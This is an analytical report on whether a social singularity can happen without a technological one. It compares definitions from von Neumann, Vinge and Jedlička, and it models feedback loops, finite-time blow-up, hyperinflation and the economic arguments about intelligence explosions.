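# Can a social singularity occur without a technological singularity?

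## What do "technological singularity" and "social singularity" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which the capabilities of machines grow beyond human control or foresight. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes this through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build still better ones. A social singularity is an abrupt break in how society works, caused by feedback within society as people react to one another and to what they expect. Most writers treat the two as a single event in which the machines come first and social upheaval follows. Whether a social singularity could occur without a technological one depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and they have had several meanings since the 1950s.

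Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving properly. The function 1/x has one at zero because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. People who applied the word to history kept the idea of a point beyond which the old rule no longer applies.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Together these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrases the conversation and doesn't date it, so the wording may be Ulam's own. Just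 before this passage, Ulam describes a different worry of von Neumann's, that humanity's interests might change and its curiosity about science might die out.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term. Near an ordinary pole, like the one 1/x has at zero, a function goes to infinity in an orderly way. Near an essential singularity, it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any neighbourhood, however small. If the two mathematicians meant the term strictly, they were picturing a future that nobody could predict, rather than a quantity growing without limit. But a remark made in conversation is probably too casual to support that reading.

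Von Neumann's own writing from those years deals with politics at least as much as with machines. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine, von Neumann (1955) traced the crisis of the time to technology's relation to geography and political organisation. His argument does not require a machine more intelligent than a human. The industrial revolution had made energy cheaper and communication faster, but human reaction times and habits still fixed most time scales. Faster technology therefore did little to shorten the time people's activities took. It let them do larger things in the same time over a larger area, and the earth's size limits that expansion. In another passage, which the Institute for Advanced Study reprinted in *Of Historical Note*, he observed that even smaller technological changes had transformed political and social relationships, and asked whether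 people could adjust "with the necessary speed".

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined it, with little reference to society, as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

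In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) joined Good's machine to von Neumann's word "singularity". Vinge saw several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. On any of these routes, he argued, progress would escape human control once a greater-than-human intelligence drove it. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge treated social changes as signs that the singularity was near, not as part of it. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas that had once needed decades to become commonplace would do so in perhaps eighteen months.

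Vinge thought von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, society would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He cited the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* foresaw an end of progress. Vinge also sketched such a future, in which hardware stops improving because engineers cannot automate the design work, nothing ever wakes up, and people see the period as a golden age.

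By Vinge's definition, a social singularity cannot occur without a technological one. Even a revolution that removed every government within a month would not count unless a superhuman mind was behind it. This answer follows from the definition alone, so it doesn't show what could happen. In his parenthesis, Vinge does make one claim about the world, that society would fail to absorb the riches. This is a forecast about adoption, which means the spread of a technology's use together with the reorganisation needed to benefit from it, and it could be wrong. A society that absorbed all the riches at once might change very abruptly. Asking about that possibility requires a definition of "social singularity" that leaves out superintelligence.

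### Positive and negative feedback

All the candidate definitions rely on feedback, which can be positive or negative. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder and the microphone picks it up again, producing a howl within a second or so. In negative feedback, a change causes a response that opposes it, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because the room has warmed up.

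Feedback can be "positive" without being welcome, and positive feedback alone does not make a singularity. Savings at compound interest grow by positive feedback but never reach infinity. The howl from a microphone too close to its speaker gets only as loud as the amplifier allows.

In society, feedback loops often work through belief. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička objects that recent scenarios in which people slowly lose influence to AI contain only positive feedback, with each harm making the next one worse and nobody pushing back.

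The same events can create positive feedback in one quantity and negative feedback in another. If a protest against AI draws in new protesters by being large and visible, that is positive feedback in the size of the protest. If the protest also leads governments to restrict AI, that is negative feedback in the use of AI. So events that slow a technology down through negative feedback can still throw a society into turmoil.

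### Four senses of "social singularity"

The phrase covers at least four ideas, and an event can fit one of them while failing the others.

Sense (a) is the most literal. Some social quantity, such as population or the yearly number of papers on a subject, has a finite-time singularity, which means that a mathematical model sends it to infinity at a definite date. For example, if a quantity doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, it doubles infinitely many times within sixteen years. A quantity that doubles every eight years also gets very large, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. No real population becomes infinite, so in practice sense (a) means that the trend must break before the predicted date. The break may be a gradual levelling off rather than an upheaval, so anyone who finds a curve of this shape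 still has to show that something in society broke down.

Sense (b) is decades older than von Neumann's remark and does not require growth. In an 1873 essay on *Determinism and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system unstable when an infinitely small variation in its present state may make a finite difference to its state within a finite time. His examples include a rock loosened by frost and balanced on "a singular point of the mountain-side", the spark that kindles a forest, and the little word that sets the world fighting. Systems theorists, who study how the parts of a complex whole interact, still use "singularity" for a threshold at which a small cause has a very large effect. A society could reach such a threshold even if its tools had not changed for centuries.

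Applying Maxwell's idea to society raises two difficulties. First, Maxwell thought that everything above a certain rank has singular points, and that things of higher rank have more of them. If every careless word that starts a war counts, history is full of social singularities and the answer to this report's question is trivially yes. A useful version of (b) must therefore add that the effect remakes institutions, meaning the lasting rules of a society and the organisations that apply them. Second, Maxwell did not think human conduct was unpredictable in general. He thought singular points were isolated and took up no appreciable part of a life, and he expected statistics to predict people in crowds fairly well. His hard case was an individual on a moral watershed, where the least deviation decides which valley he descends into. Whether a whole society can be in the same position is an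 empirical question.

In sense (c), change becomes too fast for collective decisions to keep up. In the partly joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Cam Pedersen (2026) fitted curves to five measures of AI progress and interpreted the resulting date as the time when people "lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines". On this account, the machines themselves were improving at a constant rate. Pedersen's examples of institutions already falling behind include the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, which lawmakers had postponed to 2027, and a 2023 American executive order that the government revoked in January 2025.

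Von Neumann's question about the necessary speed of adjustment also belongs under sense (c), which compares how fast events move with how fast parliaments and courts respond. A gap can open because events speed up or because these institutions slow down. Sense (c) is the hardest of the four to observe, because laws have always trailed behind the things they regulate. Something like a singularity would require more than a constant delay of, say, three years; the delay would have to keep growing until each decision dealt with a situation that no longer existed. Postponed rules and a revoked order are evidence of delay and political disagreement, but they fall well short of showing that the delay is growing in this way.

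Sense (d) comes from Jedlička's August 2026 paper, which defines the social singularity as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". Society acts as though the technological threshold were already under way, or treats its arrival as inevitable. For Jedlička, the responses must become strong enough, and embedded enough in institutions, to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest and regulatory delay do not qualify by themselves. The technological singularity may then follow anyway, or the reaction may prevent it, making the prediction self-defeating. Vinge thought prevention impossible, arguing that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

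Under sense (d) the social event can plainly come without the technological one, because all it needs is the expectation. But the definition is also narrow. If employers everywhere replaced their clerks within a year, using software that nobody regarded as a step towards superintelligence, the result might be a social catastrophe and would not be a social singularity in Jedlička's sense. (The paper is not quite consistent on this point. At one place it widens the term to cover the social dynamics that the "anticipated or actual emergence" of the technology sets off.)

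The same event can fit sense (d) and count against sense (c). Suppose that the major powers, alarmed by forecasts, agreed within a few months to halt the development of more capable AI and then enforced the agreement. This would be a clear case of (d), because expectation alone would have redirected the technology. It would also be evidence against (c), because it would be an unusually successful collective decision.

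The futurist Max Borders (2018) uses the phrase differently in *The Social Singularity*, a book about replacing governments and other hierarchies with decentralised networks. In an interview, *Can We Evolve Beyond Government?*, Borders describes the social singularity as the point beyond which people can cooperate and reach agreement so easily that they no longer need monopolistic hierarchies. An early example is the ride-hailing company Uber, which got round taxi licensing. This use overlaps somewhat with sense (c), because Borders expects a hierarchy to fail once it has more information than its members can process. But Borders defines the event by the form of government that follows, so the change could take a century and still qualify.

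### What counts as "without"

The remaining loose word is "without", which has three reasonable readings.

AI capability might be frozen, meaning that no system becomes more capable than the best one in existence on a certain date, while people keep adopting the systems they have and reorganizing their work around them. Vinge's golden age, in which hardware is very powerful but nobody can improve it further, is a future of this kind. The frozen systems might already be able to do far more than anyone has yet used them for.

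Capability might instead grow steadily, by the same amount each year, but whether growth looks steady depends on how capability is measured. One of Pedersen's measures was the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, that a dollar buys. The figures varied so widely that Pedersen took their logarithms. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth in the original figures. A test marked out of a hundred has the opposite problem, because scores must flatten near the top however capable the machines become.

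On the third reading, capability grows fast but without self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that keeps speeding up with no increase in chips, money or researchers from outside. Capability may rise exponentially, and its growth may even speed up, provided that the speeding-up depends on more of those inputs. AI systems can do part of the work of AI research, so long as their contribution is too weak to keep the acceleration going by itself. Public usage of "singularity" is looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, while describing the change as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Vinge's definition could also be met without self-sustaining acceleration, since it would include a superhuman machine that arrived slowly, at the end of a long and predictable curve.

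If "without a technological singularity" is read as allowing more growth in AI capability, examples of a social singularity are easier to find, but their cause is harder to identify. If AI became many times more capable in two years and society broke down, a sceptic could reasonably attribute the breakdown to the technology. To credit social feedback, we would need reason to think that the same rise in capability would have changed society less, or more slowly, if people had not been reacting to one another. Assuming that capability is frozen mostly removes this difficulty but fits badly with sense (d), because people who can see that AI has stopped improving have little reason to expect a singularity. They would have to be unaware of the freeze or not believe that it would last.

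## When does a feedback loop reach a singularity in the mathematical sense?

Most positive feedback loops never produce a singularity in sense (a), where a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Whether a loop does depends on how strongly the quantity's growth responds to its size and how long each cycle takes. Because each cycle takes time, society probably can't reach this kind of singularity, but social change could still accelerate very sharply.

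### Growth with and without a date

The usual model of a feedback loop is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is whatever is growing, such as the membership of a movement or the capability of an AI system, and dA/dt is its rate of growth at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent r is an elasticity, meaning that when A rises by one per cent, its rate of growth rises by about r per cent.

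If r is 0, A grows by the same amount every year, whatever its size. This is linear growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles its rate of growth, so A grows by a constant percentage every year. This is exponential growth. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth, so the percentage keeps rising. This is hyperbolic growth, the only one of the three with a singularity.

The date of the singularity comes from adding up waiting times. While A grows at the rate kA^r, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). When r is above 1, these times shrink so quickly that the whole climb from the starting size A₀ to infinity takes a finite time:

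t* = 1 / (k(r − 1)A₀^(r − 1))

When r is exactly 1, the total time rises like the logarithm of A, which has no limit, so the date never comes.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. Every version of the loop then grows at first by 10 per cent a year.

| Exponent | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 19 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (linear) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.9 | never |
| r = 1 (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | never |
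| r = 1.5 (hyperbolic) | 1.8 | 4 | 400 | year 20 |
| r = 2 (hyperbolic) | 2 | infinite | – | year 10 |

After five years, all four values are still between 1.5 and 2, so they would be hard to tell apart with rough data. With r = 2, A takes five years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Real growth runs into limits, and the simplest way to model a limit is to subtract a term that starts small. The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, behaves almost exactly like exponential growth while A is far below the ceiling K. As A approaches K, the subtracted term grows to match the first and growth stops, which produces an S-shaped curve. The spread of a new product usually has this shape, because eventually nobody is left to adopt it. A hyperbolic curve can flatten in the same way, perhaps after following its equation closely through many powers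 of ten.

### Faster than exponential, but with no singularity

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) showed this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by replacing kA^r with a general function f(A). The equation with A^r is a special case in which any growth faster than exponential does end in a singularity. Ord's subject is recursive self-improvement, but this part of the argument is ordinary calculus and works for any quantity.

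A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). If these times add up to a finite total as A goes to infinity, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay above zero, because otherwise A could stop growing at some level.

If f(A) is A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given size grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of that size. This function grows very slowly but still goes to infinity, so A has no singularity. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so a quantity that went from 10 to 100 in one year might reach 10,000 the year after and 100 million the year after that.

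A loop could behave like this if, for example, the productivity of each member of a research community rose in proportion to the logarithm of the community's size. Ord regards this as a narrow possibility within equations of this type, since any tendency for ideas to become harder to find would make growth slower than this. The example is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that accelerating growth in data is hyperbolic. If something grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued indefinitely, it would never reach infinity at any date, though many people would call it hyperbolic.

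### Loops that go round in turns

All of these equations assume that growth feeds back instantly, but the howling microphone in the previous section has a delay. If it is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research a step can take months, because somebody has to train the improved system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, a term epidemiologists use for the interval between one infection and the next.

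If every turn of the feedback loop takes the same time, a singularity is impossible however large the gains are, because only a finite number of turns fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

In the example with r = 2, waiting a year for each gain to feed back removes the singularity but postpones the explosion by only a few years. Suppose that A rises each year by a tenth of its square. It goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.22 and 1.37, and reaches about 6.1 in year 10, when the continuous version is infinite. It then passes 58 in year 13, 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16.

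Shorter turns bring A closer to the continuous curve. If the same loop turns once a month, with each turn adding a twelfth as much for a given size, A reaches about 35 in year 10. With daily turns, it reaches about 580. A stays finite for any fixed turn length, even one second.

To get a singularity, the turns themselves have to keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement, which has two parts:

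- The lengths of all the turns, added together, must come to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite stretch.
- The gains from all the turns, added together, must have no limit.

A loop reaches a singularity only if its turns take a finite total time and A grows without limit. Suppose the turns take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on. Their lengths approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by an enormous number. If the lengths shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for the nth turn, their total is finite. The gains could then shrink like 1, a half, a third and a quarter, and A would still pass every level before a fixed date. In a loop that goes in steps, the slope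 of A's curve, its rise divided by its run, can become infinite in finite time only if the run shrinks toward zero.

Ord's illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and run on those same computers. Each time the computers double in speed, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 4 years.

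The original argument, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes spending as a factor. Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in four to five years with high spending on artificial researchers, and in about eleven years with a tenth of that spending. Solomonoff did not believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially.

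Ord objects that each turn of the loop takes time, because new chips need factories and new models need training. He thinks it highly unlikely that the time for any of these steps can shrink indefinitely towards zero. Once the turns reach a minimum length, a loop that multiplies A by a constant factor each turn grows exponentially, at the high rate it has reached by then.

### Overlapping and irregular turns

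In real loops, research groups finish their work at different times, and one turn often starts before the last one has ended. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, therefore modelled a continuous stream of improvements, each of which adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. With no delay and their illustrative values, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a delay of three months, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. They also proved that there is still no singularity when improvements arrive at random times.

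*Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) proves that an equation can still reach infinity in finite time when its delays are spread over the whole of the past, which includes arbitrarily short delays. A minimum delay therefore prevents a singularity, but a long average delay isn't enough, because growth through the fastest route around the loop could still run away.

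Li and colleagues add that their result does not apply to a system with a second feedback channel that works instantly, and in some models a delay makes matters worse. *Delay-induced blow-up in a limit-cycle oscillation model* (2018) describes an equation whose solution reaches infinity only if the equation includes a delay. If everything in an equation depended on its state a fixed time ago, the solution could not reach infinity within that time, so this blow-up must involve a term that acts instantly. A plausible social version would be enthusiasm that spreads immediately while the restraint on it arrives late, although nothing that passes through a person is literally immediate.

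### What this implies for social loops

Ord's paper is about AI research, so applying its theorem to society is an inference. The inference seems mathematically safe because the proof doesn't depend on what A measures, but it is uncertain whether social loops have turns with a minimum length.

Many social feedback loops currently depend on steps that take people time. A company that saves money by using AI can put the savings into more AI in next year's budget. A manager hires people who share the manager's methods, and some of them choose the next recruits. A court ruling encourages similar lawsuits, which lead to further rulings. A party that wins an election can change the voting rules in its own favour before the next one. Each turn of these positive feedback loops takes from a few weeks to several years. People can shorten the turns, but they still need some time to read, argue, count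 votes and change jobs. If that time has a lower limit, none of these loops can have a finite-time singularity.

Many social measures also fail the theorem's other condition. The share of companies that use AI cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its future gains add up to a finite amount. Even infinitely many turns of the feedback loop would not produce a singularity in such a measure.

Social change can still accelerate sharply. Suppose an administrative loop adds 10 per cent to a quantity on every turn, and over several years officials cut its length from a year to a month. Growth would rise from 10 per cent a year to about 214 per cent a year, even though the gain per turn stayed the same. People living through those years could easily mistake this steep acceleration for the start of a singularity, but growth would be exponential again once the loop stopped getting shorter.

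A minimum cycle length can also cause a crisis instead of preventing one. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) starts from an equation for city growth that Luís Bettencourt and colleagues developed. In that equation, wealth and resource use grow proportionally faster than population, so a growing city's demand would become infinite at a definite date. A major innovation can reset the equation and postpone that date, but the larger the city, the sooner it needs the next innovation. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected like one giant city would eventually collapse or shrink back, because people couldn't shorten their own cycles enough to produce innovations as fast as it needed them.

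The evidence for the story is thin. The exponents for cities come largely from comparing large and small cities at one point in time, and *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a study of Swedish city regions, found that growth within a city over time follows a different pattern from the differences between cities. But the worry about timing does not depend on that equation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, likewise expects decisions to come up on a far shorter timescale than human institutions normally work to. That would be a singularity in sense (c), where change outruns collective decisions, and a minimum time for institutions to respond makes it more likely.

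### Could some social loops turn fast enough?

Budgets and elections are slow, but traders and their software react within seconds, and a post can reach millions of people in an afternoon. Prices look like the best candidate for a singularity because they have no upper limit.

The worst inflation on record took place in Hungary after the Second World War. One US dollar cost about 100 pengő in early July 1945 and 6 × 10²⁴ pengő in mid-July 1946. Mizuno, Takayasu and Takayasu found in *The mechanism of double exponential growth in hyper-inflation* that the exchange rate grew exponentially for roughly the first 220 days. After that its logarithm grew exponentially, as happens when a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, and prices took less and less time to double. They attribute the change to expectations. When prices jump, people expect even bigger jumps and raise their own prices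 accordingly.

In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou fitted the same episode with a curve that does have a singularity, and they report good fits for Germany, Peru and Bolivia as well. They point out that the two kinds of curve are practically indistinguishable until the time left before the singularity is about as short as one step of the process. They also state that a true singularity is impossible when time moves in steps, so Ord's point about fixed turns holds for a social loop too. The data alone therefore can't show which description is right, but if repricing takes some minimum time, the argument about turns rules out a true singularity.

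A shrinking doubling time does not show that a loop is approaching a singularity. As Ord notes, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, because each turn has a larger effect. This happens in the model of Mizuno and colleagues, where the steps stay equal. In an actual hyperinflation the turns do get shorter, and employers may have to pay wages every day, but the turns cannot keep getting shorter for ever. The Hungarian government ended the process by replacing the pengő with the forint at 4 × 10²⁹ to one. A social loop had destroyed a currency within about a year, with no singularity and no new technology. It is less clear how far expectations alone were responsible, since both models leave out the printing of money, and Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that rapid growth in the money supply always accompanies high inflation.

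Online attention turns even faster than prices, but it is limited by the hours people have to look at things. According to the *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021), collective attention to a topic typically grows quickly, peaks and then slowly decays. Because the gains are bounded, this loop fails the theorem's second condition however quickly people share and reply. A burst of attention might still set off something larger, such as a bank run or a change of government, but that would be a separate loop with its own turns.

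Ord makes a similar argument about the fast loops within AI research. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds and benefit at once. But if the underlying model stays the same, he expects the improvements to run out quickly, because the software is only a small part of what makes the system capable. Fast social loops similarly sit inside slower ones. Traders can reprice a company many times a second, but the company still needs months to build a factory.

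AI might speed up the slow parts, and Wong and Bartlett raise a version of this possibility. In their account, the intervals between necessary innovations have an infinite sum as long as the exponent in the city equation is below 2. For cities today, it is about 1.2 on some measures. They suggest that the exponent might rise above 2 if exchanges between artificial agents came to dominate society. The intervals would then have a finite sum, which is the Zeno condition. The threshold of 2 seems to depend on an unstated assumption that the population rises by about the same amount in each cycle. If each cycle multiplied the population by the same factor, the sum would be finite for any exponent above 1. In either case, the sum describes how quickly innovations would be needed, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could supply them at that pace.

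If a permit takes twelve months and officials spend nine of them reading and drafting, AI that did this work instantly would cut the process to three months, the period the law allows for objections. Better AI would not shorten it further. A legislature could abolish the objection period and let software handle the whole procedure, and the turn might then last seconds. The daily-turn example suggests how much difference this drastic change could make. But the turn would still have a minimum length, because computation and communication take time.

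If AI capability is frozen, existing systems can shorten administrative cycles only up to a limit. Shortening them indefinitely would require systems that kept getting faster or better. The loop would then no longer be purely social, because it would depend on improvements in the technology. Models that couple several such loops need separate treatment, as does the long period in which world population grew roughly hyperbolically.

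### Singularities with no loop behind them

A social statistic can go to infinity without any feedback. For a court that can decide 100 cases a month, the simplest mathematical model of a queue gives the average time a case spends in the court, in months, as 1 divided by the spare capacity (100 minus the number of new cases a month). That is a tenth of a month with 90 new cases a month, one month with 99, and ten months with 99.9. If the number of new cases starts at 90 a month and rises by one each month, the formula gives an infinite delay after ten months, although the caseload has grown only linearly.

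Ord describes a similar case in measures of AI, where the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent, although nothing dramatic need happen on that day. He calls this a coordinate singularity, a term borrowed from physics, because it exists only as a result of the choice of measure. Switching to the percentage of correct answers removes it, but taking logarithms does not, because the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite.

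The court's singularity is partly of this kind. Its formula gives the long-run average wait at a steady caseload, and the actual wait in month ten is still finite. But once more than 100 new cases arrive each month, the backlog and the wait grow every month until the court gets more judges or fewer people sue.

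## Do the arguments for and against a technological singularity apply to society?

The equations in the previous section show what follows if each round of growth strengthens the next, but not whether any real process behaves that way. Writers on AI have argued about this for sixty years. Most of their arguments concern sustained acceleration in machine capability, and each has a premise that may or may not hold for a firm, a state or a culture. The premises about improvement fit society worst, because a machine explosion requires every generation to be better than the last, whereas a social singularity in senses (b), (c) or (d) requires only a large change, which could be for the worse.

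### Designers that build better designers

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works only because the ability being improved, the machine's intellect, is also used to make the improvements. Most inventions lack this property. A faster car, for example, does little to speed up the design of the next car.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into steps. If people can build an AI more intelligent than any human, and every such AI can build a successor that improves on it by at least the same factor, then the sequence eventually passes any level of intelligence, including that of an AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

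A good deal depends on whether the gains stay proportionate. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times better than the starting point. Chalmers also considers how the thesis might fail, with gains that halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on. In that case, even infinitely many generations would produce a total improvement of only about 21 per cent. Any date would depend on how long each generation takes, which neither calculation includes.

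Chalmers then shows that the argument works without the concept of intelligence. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first, and the absence of "defeaters" such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention. He was writing about cognitive systems, so applying the argument to institutions stretches it. But he counts placing a human brain in an ever more sophisticated environment as one possible route to greater intelligence, and institutions are a large part of anyone's environment.

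The social counterpart of Good's machine would be an institution that improves how institutions are made. Science is a candidate because it produces instruments and methods for doing more science. Markets are another, because the profits of existing firms finance new ones, and constitutions are a third, because they contain rules for changing their own rules.

Science and markets have compounded. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the American economy has grown by an average of 2 per cent a year for the past 200 years, which compounds to roughly fiftyfold. But the rate stayed about the same while spending on research rose substantially, so this was ordinary exponential growth that needed growing inputs to continue. Constitutions have compounded much less. Americans have amended theirs 27 times and have never changed Article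 V, which sets out how to amend it.

One reason for the difference is that new machine designs are easier to test than new constitutions. An engineer can find out within days or months whether a new design beats the old one. People have to live under a new constitution through several elections and probably a crisis to find out whether it is better, and by then so much else has changed that they will disagree about the result. There is also no accepted scale on which one constitution is 10 per cent better than another. Chalmers concedes that even for machines, the argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. Finally, people who write constitutions usually want them to be hard to change, which in Chalmers's terms is a deliberate defeater.

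So Good's argument gives little reason to expect runaway improvement in institutions, but they could still undergo runaway change. If a government rewrote its own rule-making procedures every month, and each rewrite made the next one easier, citizens and courts would soon lose track of which rules applied. That would be a case of sense (c) even if every new set of rules was worse than the one before.

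### Unpredictability without a superior mind

Vinge argued that people cannot foresee events driven by intelligences greater than their own. Society by itself seems to lack such intelligences, since it consists of people with ordinary human brains, so his argument does not seem to apply to it.

But a gap in knowledge can have much the same effect as a gap in intelligence. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses an air conditioner to suggest how a superhuman machine's plans might look to people. Somebody in 1517 who saw its design could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yet people in 1517 had more or less the same brains as people in 2017, so accumulated knowledge produced the gap without any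 superhuman mind.

This gap took about twenty generations to open, and each generation only had to get used to its own share of the change. A social singularity would need something similar to happen within a decade or so, and nothing in the example suggests that it could.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) compares what superintelligent participants and ordinary human observers might experience during an intelligence explosion. In a purely social singularity, by contrast, the observers are also the participants, and their forecasts change the outcome, as in a bank run. This gives society a source of unpredictability that Vinge's argument doesn't mention and that needs no new technology.

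Unpredictability alone is common, though. Nobody can reliably predict next month's share prices, yet society continues to function. Vinge's conclusion applies to sense (b) only if an unforeseen event also remakes institutions.

### Do ideas run out?

The best-known economic objection to an intelligence explosion is that each discovery makes the next one harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply across various industries, products and firms.

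Their leading example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, the period that the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The industry therefore had to expand its research effort by about 7 per cent a year to keep the same pace.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. Every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

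It might still be outweighed. Economists often write the growth of ideas as

dA/dt = δHA^(1 − β)

where A is the stock of ideas, H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and with a fixed number of researchers the percentage growth rate falls. But suppose AI systems do the research, and better ideas allow proportionally more of them to run. H then rises with A, and the exponent on A becomes 2 − β. For any β below 1 that exponent is above 1, which is the condition for hyperbolic growth. Human researchers don't multiply in this way, or at least not quickly, because raising and training one takes more than twenty years.

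The argument from diminishing returns probably applies to social progress, but hardly at all to social disruption. Reform probably draws on a limited stock of possible improvements. A country can give the vote to all adults only once, and later changes to its electoral law are likely to matter less. Upheaval isn't limited in the same way. A government can nationalise the banks, its successor can privatise them, and the next can nationalise them again, with large effects each time and no new ideas.

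The premise is also disputed for research itself. Fort and colleagues followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per dollar of research rose from 1977 to 2017. They estimated that a firm that spent 1 per cent more on research got about 0.26 per cent more patents early in the period and about 0.48 per cent more by the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker stayed fairly steady, but the growth that firms achieved for other reasons declined. Patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and any ideas that have become scarce could be of a kind that nobody patents.

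Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes the stronger claim that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity, because innovative firms struggle to gain market share. This doesn't quite match the finding about individual firms. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by Goldschlag's employer, the Economic Innovation Group, summarises that finding as ideas being no harder to translate into firm growth than before. On either account, some of what holds growth back lies outside research, perhaps in regulation, market structure or the way ideas spread between firms. Changing those things could raise growth without any new discoveries, but only once. A runaway process would require each obstacle removed to make the next one easier to remove, and I know of no evidence that it does.

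### Bottlenecks and parallel work

A process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. Thorstad describes an algorithm in which engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work but not the rest. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Official permits with a fixed objection period are limited in the same way, because faster processing doesn't shorten that period.

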